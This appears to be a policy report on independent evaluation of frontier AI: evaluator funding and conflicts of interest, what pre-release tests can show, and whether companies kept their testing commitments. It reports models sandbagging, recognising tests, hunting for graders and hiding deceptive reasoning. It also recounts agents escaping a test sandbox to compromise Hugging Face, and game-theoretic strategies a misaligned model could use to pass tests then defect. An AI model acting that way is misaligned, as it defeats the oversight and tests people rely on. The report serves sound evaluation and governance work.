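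Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, is stricter than the checklist in some respects. Transluce refuses any funding that gives the funder editorial control, holds no equity in AI developers, and removes people from an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. It may accept payment for evaluations but had done no paid ones when the policy was updated.

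The policy also discloses that in 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None of its revenue came from the companies themselves. These donors have no contractual hold over Transluce, but if they own shares in their employer, a damaging report on it could reduce how much they can give. The figures count only people who were employees when they donated, so they would miss former employees who kept their shares. Transluce still publishes far more about its donors than most organisations do, and readers can use this information to judge its reports.

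METR also relies on philanthropy. It said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free model access and computing credits. Philanthropic funding means that METR, like Transluce, does not need fees from developers, but it still needs access to their models.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field. No evaluator would then depend on one developer's fee. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first money. This is practical because the forum already brings these companies together, but the forum is their own industry body. If it also controlled the grants, an evaluator that angered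 the whole industry would have no other source of funding. A compulsory levy, distributed by a board without a developer majority, would avoid this.

A fund can pay for evaluations and still let developers choose who does them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, objects that safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators, its design would include two of the four changes made in Gujarat.

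Accreditation formally recognises that an evaluator is competent to do a certain kind of work. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a team could qualify for cybersecurity without claiming expertise in biology. They also want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. However, accreditation favours firms that already hold credentials. Desai (2026), whose company sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Her company may well do the work properly, but people who would profit from an entry requirement shouldn't be the only ones to write it.

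Brundage and colleagues would answer Desai's question with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American public companies' auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But under the 2002 law, companies still hired their own auditors. As Duflo and colleagues recount, the law created a body that could license, investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator had also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

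Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and should be routine. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard template for reporting how an AI evaluation was done, notes that researchers have long understood why disclosure matters, yet the independence of AI auditors remains a concern. Disclosure helps readers discount a biased report but doesn't make the report less biased. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose cooling-off periods, during which people can't move from a developer to an evaluator of that developer, or from the evaluator to the developer. A ban on moving from evaluator to developer would have dealt with the job talks during METR's assessment.

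Even with all these measures in place and an auditor with no conflicts of interest, an audit could still be useless if the law requires it to examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of automated hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

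A developer could also reduce its influence over its evaluators without waiting for a new institution. It could name the evaluators for its next several releases before testing of the first begins, and promise to replace an evaluator only for reasons it publishes. An evaluator would then have much less to lose from a harsh report.

### The cost of strict rules

Strict independence rules shrink the pool of qualified evaluators, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. The field is so young that excluding anyone with ties to a developer in the past 48 months would rule out much of the relevant experience. Cooling-off periods also make recruitment harder. Researchers who join a nonprofit evaluator already give up a higher salary elsewhere, and a two-year ban on working for a developer afterwards would be a further sacrifice.

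The earlier example, in which a pass raised the regulator's belief from 0.7 to 0.917, can also be used to compare competence with independence. Suppose strict rules leave only an inexperienced evaluator, entirely independent, that still passes 95% of safe models but passes 60% of unsafe ones instead of 20%. A pass from this evaluator raises the belief only to

0.665 / (0.665 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.787,

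just short of the 0.8 that the regulator requires, so it refuses the model. Now suppose the original, more skilled evaluator has a conflict of interest and reports one failure in four as a pass. It then passes 96.25% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones, and a pass raises the belief to 0.849. In this example, a pass from the conflicted expert is stronger evidence than one from the independent novice until the expert is hiding about half of all failures.

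So a blanket ban could leave the public worse informed. But the regulator would need to know how often the expert hides failures, which is much harder to check than a novice's competence. The regulator can give the novice a model with a known flaw and see whether the test finds it. The expert might pass the same check and still understate failures when a large contract is at stake. It would also probably hide failures most often for the most valuable releases, where an honest report matters most.

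Barring people with conflicts of interest from particular roles would lose less expertise than excluding them or their whole organisations from the evaluation. Bak-Coleman cites the procedures of two American heart associations, under which a panel member with a tie to a relevant company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a recent employee of the developer explain how its systems work and where to look for problems, while people without ties choose the tests, judge the results and sign the report. Brundage and colleagues also suggest subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. A small independent team could then hire specialists for part of the work.

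## What can a test before release show?

Passing a test before release does not prove that a model is safe, even if an expert evaluator with no ties to the developer gets full access to the release version, spends six weeks testing it and publishes everything. The model may be capable of more than the evaluator managed to draw out, or it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The worst harm may also come from a model that the developer never releases.

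### Finding a danger and ruling one out

One success proves that a model can do a task. A model that breaks into a practice network, for example, can break into networks of that kind. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do the task, because the evaluator may have given poor instructions, provided the wrong tools or stopped too early. Capability tests therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

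Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out what a model can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, lists the main methods. Evaluators can reword the instructions, retrain the model on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards, or build software around it that lets it use tools and review its own work. The institute acknowledged that its own elicitation fell far short of what a determined attacker might achieve. It also thought the science was too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe.

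A test can miss a capability if the evaluator makes too few attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries three times has an 86% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one. The evaluator's report of no successes would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model can't break in.

Thorough elicitation takes time. In the institute's early plan, automated tests could run within a few days but left evaluators with little confidence that they had seen the model's best performance. The most intensive work, with expert attackers and sometimes studies of human users, could take several weeks. The institute found that scores varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if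 they tune their methods on the same tasks they use for scoring.

Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests that closely resemble real use, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over ten million uses, that would be 30,000 incidents. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

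### Models that recognise a test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces reasoning that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote during a biology test. According to documents given to the model, a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by answering some questions wrongly. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. The model's recognition of a test made its behaviour look better than its original plan.

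Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and measure it in several ways. One is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 746 transcripts, 413 of them from evaluations. Earlier research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that frontier models answer such questions correctly far more often than they would by chance.

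A model may also distinguish tests from real use even when its output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the classifier identified the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests and the improvement followed a regular mathematical pattern. If that pattern continues, the most capable models will be the hardest to test.

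Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of such statements rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Some models searched the test computer for the program that would grade them. How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely did so in its evaluations, though they may sometimes have noticed without writing it down.

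A model that recognises a test might still behave normally. To find out, researchers keep the test the same and change the model's awareness of it, either by editing its written reasoning or by adjusting its internal activity. The results conflict:

- According to Hobbhahn, removing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and inserting it made such behaviour less common.
- Anthropic suppressed awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave when a test gave it the opportunity, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts.
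- Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.
- The same review cites Knecht and colleagues, who found small effects at most when they inserted or removed stated awareness in reasoning models with downloadable weights.

Awareness of being tested clearly makes some models behave better during tests, but evaluators can't assume it will have the same effect on the next model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect separately for each model, which takes time and usually requires access to the model's internals.

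An evaluator may be unable to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. The decision was sensible, and commitments need to allow for it. If a commitment covers only passes and failures, a developer could release the model after an inconclusive test and say it had kept the commitment.

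### The game between an evaluator and a strategic model

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to analyze what a test reveals about a model that acts strategically. Their analysis applies even if the model isn't conscious and has no real desires. For example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to remove those that copied themselves too quickly by checking their speed in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly except in those episodes.

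In the simplest game, an evaluator tests one copy of a model. The copy either complies or defects by doing something the evaluator would reject. If it complies, the evaluator deploys the model, and another copy acts in the real world. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, gets 1 if the deployed copy defects and 0 otherwise. The evaluator gets 1 if the deployed copy complies, −1 if it defects, and 0 if the model isn't deployed.

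A misaligned model that can recognise the test will comply in it and defect afterwards, so the test reveals nothing. If the model can't tell the two situations apart, it has to use the same probability of defecting, *p*, in both. It gets its reward only if the tested copy complies and the deployed copy defects, which happens with probability

(1 − *p*) × *p*.

Even one test helps if a misaligned model can't recognise it. If the model defects with probability *p* in both the test and deployment, the chance that it passes the test and then defects in deployment is *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is one half. The evaluator then catches the model half the time, and the model reaches deployment and defects only a quarter of the time.

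Kovařík and colleagues extend the game to a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests and then, if it passes them all, completes 10,000 real tasks. The assistant defects if it deliberately writes code with a security flaw. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. The results below come from their model, and the company's updated belief is calculated from the same numbers.

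| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes every test | Company's belief that it is misaligned after a pass | Average number of flaws if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects 1% of the time, whatever happens | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Acts strategically but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Acts strategically and recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In all three cases, the company sees a perfect score on 1,000 tests. What it should conclude depends almost entirely on whether the assistant can recognise tests and behave differently when it does, which the company can't tell from the score.

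The strategic assistant in the middle row defects about once in 1,001 tasks, because a higher rate would make it too likely to fail the test. This assumes that it gains nothing from complying after deployment. If complying were worth even a thousandth as much to it as defecting, it would never defect, because defecting during a test could prevent its deployment. Tests that a model can't recognise may therefore improve the behaviour of a misaligned model without exposing it.

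Adding more tests doesn't always help. Suppose the assistant can't recognise a test, but one real task in a hundred contains an unmistakable sign that it is real. The assistant's best strategy is then to comply until it sees such a sign. It would pass every test, even if a million more were added, and insert about 100 flaws after deployment. More tests also don't help if the assistant can write harmful flaws that the evaluator overlooks or takes for honest mistakes, because it can then insert them during the tests too.

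Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying these simple games too directly to real AI systems. Nobody knows how often real systems are misaligned, and the AIs in the games plan far more consistently than the experiments on awareness suggest current models do. But the games show which assumption every favourable test result relies on.

### Harm before release

Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars and toys. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI is different because having it or using it inside a company can endanger the public. Someone could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or AI agents could pursue goals nobody gave them, perhaps even during training. A test just before release comes too late for any of these. METR still considered such tests probably necessary,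 but not sufficient.

The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many copies of the models found ways to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and broke into outside systems while looking for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and announced its involvement two days later.

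Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a commitment to test every model before release would not have applied to it. Legal duties may have the same gap. Constantin (2026) reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model (*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

The harm also happened during a test. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full capabilities. Testing full capabilities well requires this, so the most informative evaluations can also be the most dangerous to run. A commitment that gives outsiders access to models without safeguards should therefore also require secure test conditions.

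Much of the risk came from OpenAI's practices. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents misusing a shared service during the same evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI had systems that monitored models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. No test of the model alone could have shown that the monitors were off or that staff would let the evaluation continue.

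After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. It found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it illustrates how a test of a bare model could greatly overstate the danger to customers, and how a test of a finished product could miss much of the danger inside the company that built it.

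### Changes after release

A test result can also go out of date. The developer may change the model's tools or filters, as discussed earlier, and UK AISI recommended testing again after significant changes. Outsiders may publish better software for running AI agents or find a new way round safeguards, which can make a model more dangerous than it was when tested, even if nobody has altered it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a change that would overturn a test's result. The chance that at least one such change happens within a year is then 46%. If the conclusion expires after three months, the chance that it becomes wrong before then is 14%. The real rate is unknown and surely differs between models, but anyone who states a conclusion with no expiry date implicitly assumes that the rate is zero.

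### Earlier tests and deeper access

To address the timing problem, METR mainly proposes testing earlier, at the latest before a company's staff begin to use a model widely. However, the research model in the Hugging Face incident was still under evaluation, so even a test at that point might have come too late. Before training a model, developers would also need to forecast what it will be able to do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) discusses early warning signs of new capabilities and ways to decide which training runs need more extensive evaluation. Repeated testing would take many more hours from evaluators, who are already scarce, so a quick automated check could show when a model needs a full evaluation.

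Evaluators could also assess the company periodically instead of waiting for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make such an operation highly resistant to being shut down. It expected the danger to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Readers could see from the dates which period the conclusion covered and roughly when to stop relying on it.

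One experiment suggests how the deeper access that Apollo Research wants could help with testing models that recognise tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. It is harder to know whether this works on a model that developed the habit without being deliberately trained to, because nobody can be sure in advance how it normally behaves.

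*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it. But developers can make this reasoning unreliable as evidence by training against it. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour. They expect methods that examine a model's internals to be harder to deceive than ordinary tests, but not impossible to deceive.

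Evaluators could also make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes research scenarios in which a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 didn't express disbelief that it was doing real work inside Anthropic, although it generally became more suspicious when the scenario included a threat to replace it. As models improve, they will help evaluators write convincing scenarios, but they will also get better at spotting artificial ones. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question which ability will improve faster.

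### How much weight a pass can bear

In the earlier example, a pass raised the regulator's belief that a model was safe from 0.7 to 0.917, above the 0.8 it required. Now suppose that some unsafe models recognise the test and always pass it, while the other unsafe models still pass 20% of the time. If more than about 44% of unsafe models recognise the test, a pass no longer raises the regulator's belief to 0.8, and the regulator should refuse the model unless there is other evidence that it is safe. Even at 44%, a failure would be a serious warning, because it would lower the regulator's belief to about 0.2.

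Because of this asymmetry, a developer should treat a failure as a reason to delay or change a release, but should need more than a pass to go ahead. Other evidence could include records of how the model behaved during training, proof that monitoring is running, and reports of incidents in earlier use. These sources are useful partly because they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises a formal test may not recognise that someone will later review its ordinary work.

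A developer that commits only to a test before release can honestly promise a statement like this: "Between these dates, these evaluators ran these tests on this version of the model, with this access and these safeguards in place. They found the following dangers, looked for others without finding them, and could not examine the rest." It can't honestly promise that the model is safe, that no harm occurred before the test, or that the findings will still hold after the next update.

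## Did companies keep their promises of 2023 to 2025?

None of the joint promises that AI companies made to governments between 2023 and 2025 specified who would test a model, what access the testers would have or how long they would get. At least one company missed the deadline it had promised to meet for publishing a safety framework. Few releases clearly broke a promise about outside testing, because the promises were loose and companies disclosed little.

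People who accuse a company of breaking its word may be describing any of three situations:

- Breach: the company did something that its promise ruled out.
- Loose wording: the company disappointed people, but the text allowed what it did.
- Lack of evidence: outsiders can't tell what the company did.

### Washington, Bletchley and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment covered red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Companies promised a testing regime "including drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" of models within scope, in the wording reproduced by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary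 Commitments to the White House?*

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had not promised to test it. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. This brought in companies behind the frontier, but it left out any new model weaker than the company's best. The promise of "drawing on" experts was easy to keep, since a company could hire a biologist for an afternoon and publish its own account of the results.

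In November 2023, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for better evaluation metrics and testing tools. In a separate statement, the summit's British chair recorded that governments and leading companies both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. The statement set no deadline or level of access, so a company could refuse a particular testing request without breaching any specific term.

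Sixteen companies made more detailed promises at the next summit, in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses a frontier model's risks before deploying it. If it can't keep those risks below thresholds it has set, it must not deploy the model. The companies also affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including outside red-teaming for severe threats.

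Other clauses weaken this commitment considerably. Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, but a company could meet that requirement by stating that none do. The text defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind could say that none of its models qualified.

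One of the Seoul promises was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen were on METR's list of companies with published frameworks that December. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were not. METR may have left out documents that some of them would call frameworks. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had not yet published one, which put it in breach more than a year after the deadline. The index found no framework from Mistral either.

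### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of whether companies kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text, and applied them to all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

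Two researchers working from the same documents independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, which sometimes made it hard to judge whether a company had kept its promise.

The average score was 53.3%. The table gives each company's overall score and its results on two indicators that matter for outside testing.

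| Company | Overall score | Evidence of outside red-teaming | Published results of adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | No |
| IBM | 53% | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | 50% | No | No |
| Palantir | 47% | No | No |
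| Cohere | 43% | Yes | No |
| Scale AI | 40% | Yes | No |
| Adobe | 37% | No | No |
| Inflection | 37% | No | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | Yes | No |
| Apple | 13% | No | No |

The study's text gives lower scores for Palantir and Scale AI, but the scores shown here are the ones that produce its published average.

Eight of the 16 companies showed evidence of outside red-teaming, and only three of those also published the results of adversarial testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, which included biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

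A "no" in the table means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Amazon, for example, got no credit for outside red-teaming, although the researchers note elsewhere in the study that Amazon reported using it and didn't publish the results.

A "yes" can be just as misleading, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard. Anthropic earned its point for outside red-teaming by working with biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. These are real efforts, but they don't establish that the company kept its promise to have outsiders test every major release.

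The study also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest, but membership itself earned companies credit for sharing information. The researchers recommend that companies report within six months what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

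### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their overall safety practices. Its summer 2026 index assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. The other three companies, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33), failed.

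These grades don't measure whether companies kept their promises. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still keep all its promises about testing.

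The index's evidence on outside testing is more useful here than the grades. It records what each company disclosed about one recent flagship model.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators before release | Longest continuous access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | Company summary; evaluator may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, UK AISI, CAISI | Two to three weeks | Company has the final say in its own report; evaluators need approval to publish pre-release results |
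| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Company summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, some of them advising on biosecurity | Not stated | Company summary of at least some findings |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | Not stated | Nothing found |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to the company | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | Not stated | Nothing found |

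Outside testing had become normal at four of the nine companies, but the public still depended on those companies for most of what it learned. Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, named only one outside evaluator. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of independent experts checking any of the nine companies' own dangerous-capability tests. It also warns that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

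Two survey answers show how a company could keep to the wording of its promises and still weaken the testing. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad use inside the company, whereas Meta said its outside tests came before such use. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but didn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment. Google DeepMind said it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and didn't mention them in the model card, the short document describing the model. The changes may have been harmless, but nobody outside the company could have known to ask about them.

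An earlier edition of the index found that only three of the seven companies it covered reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. One reviewer for that edition told the Future of Life Institute that "minimal overall investment" in outside evaluation further lowered their confidence that companies were detecting dangers in time. The two editions cover different companies, so comparing them can't show how much the whole industry has improved.

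### Disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had described the March version as experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It responded to the letter that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

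Nobody disputes that the report came after the release. However, the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so this looks more like a case of loose wording than a clear breach. Calling the model "experimental" is still a weak defence, because the public could already use it and the label doesn't make misuse less likely. Google's answer gave no dates, so there isn't enough evidence to tell whether outsiders had finished their tests before 25 March.

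In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. People familiar with the process said that some testers had less than a week for the upcoming o3 model, while GPT-4's testers were given six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

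Both accounts could be true, since automated tests save time but can't replace weeks of expert work. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum length for tests, so even the shortest reported period would not have breached them. OpenAI reported that the longest access any evaluator had to GPT-5.5 was two to three weeks. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it is only the maximum and concerns a different model a year later.

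Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The White House commitments, as worded in September 2023, covered a new model only if it was more powerful overall than the company's best existing model, and OpenAI could reasonably say that GPT-4.1 wasn't. Exempting minor releases may be a sensible way to save effort, but the company itself decides which releases are minor.

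Of the companies that reported no outside testing in 2026, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai had affirmed outside red-teaming at Seoul. xAI's and Mistral's documents don't mention any, so outsiders can't tell whether they did it. Z.ai said that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. This is the strongest case for a breach of a testing promise, although Z.ai could argue that the promise didn't cover GLM-5 because it didn't match the most advanced models. DeepSeek and Alibaba also reported no outside testing, but they were not among the sixteen companies at Seoul, so they broke no promise made there.

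### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies can also avoid a breach by changing the promise. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. The Seoul text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments also says that companies' approaches to the promised outcomes "may evolve", as long as the companies explain why in public. Read literally, this applies even to the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high.

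Revision lets companies improve their frameworks. METR notes that policies may change as developers learn more about the risks and improve their tests. Google DeepMind's later frameworks, for example, added manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

However, companies have also used revisions to loosen their most expensive promises. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous:

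- Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on competitors. It moved other measures into recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.
- OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.
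- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, in one reviewer's judgement.
- Meta's earlier framework, as METR quotes it, said "we will stop development" if a model reached critical risk that Meta couldn't mitigate. A reviewer found that Meta had since retreated from its pause commitments.

The companies mainly argue that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. GovAI defends Anthropic's rewrite by arguing that honest limits are better than promises a company won't keep, which is also somewhat persuasive. But conditional promises break down easily, and the index's reviewers think they give companies an incentive to join a collective race to the bottom.

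Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, telling the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't quite support this. They allow weaker safeguards under certain conditions, which is a serious loosening but not a plan to release unsafe models regardless.

Promises of outside scrutiny, however, have become stronger. Anthropic's revised policy added outside review of some risk reports, and the index credits the company with committing to third-party audits. So outsiders may now be more likely to report on a dangerous model, but the developer has promised less about how it will respond.

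A promise restrains a developer less if the developer can revise it. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test, and holding back a model that failed would cost it $50 million. If it can rewrite the promise the same day, and public criticism would cost it only $10 million, it will rewrite the promise. The promise then restrains the developer only when keeping it costs less than $10 million.

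If each revision took effect six months after the developer announced it, a developer that could fix its model in three months couldn't release it any sooner by rewriting the promise. A notice period therefore lets a company correct mistakes in its promise while making it harder to avoid the consequences of a recent test result. Keeping the old rules for any model whose training began under them would have much the same effect.

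Revisions also make breaches harder to find. If a company amends its framework the day before it releases a model, the release may comply with the new text even if it would have breached the old one. Anyone checking the company's record needs to compare the release with the version in force when training or testing began, and to know whether the company already had the test results when it made the change.

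### Were there any auditors to hire?

In reply to critics, some Anthropic staff have argued publicly that outside checks were scarce because no outside organisation could yet carry out a strong audit of a frontier developer. Anthropic had instead promised to seek comments from outside experts and to fund new evaluators.

METR staff accepted part of this, saying that METR was short of people and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice. But they considered companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. METR had said that some of its early work fell short of a proper evaluation, partly because it lacked the necessary access. Its staff also suggested less demanding forms of oversight, such as commenting on a company's test plans, going through a good-practice checklist, or having one METR employee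 observe from inside the company.

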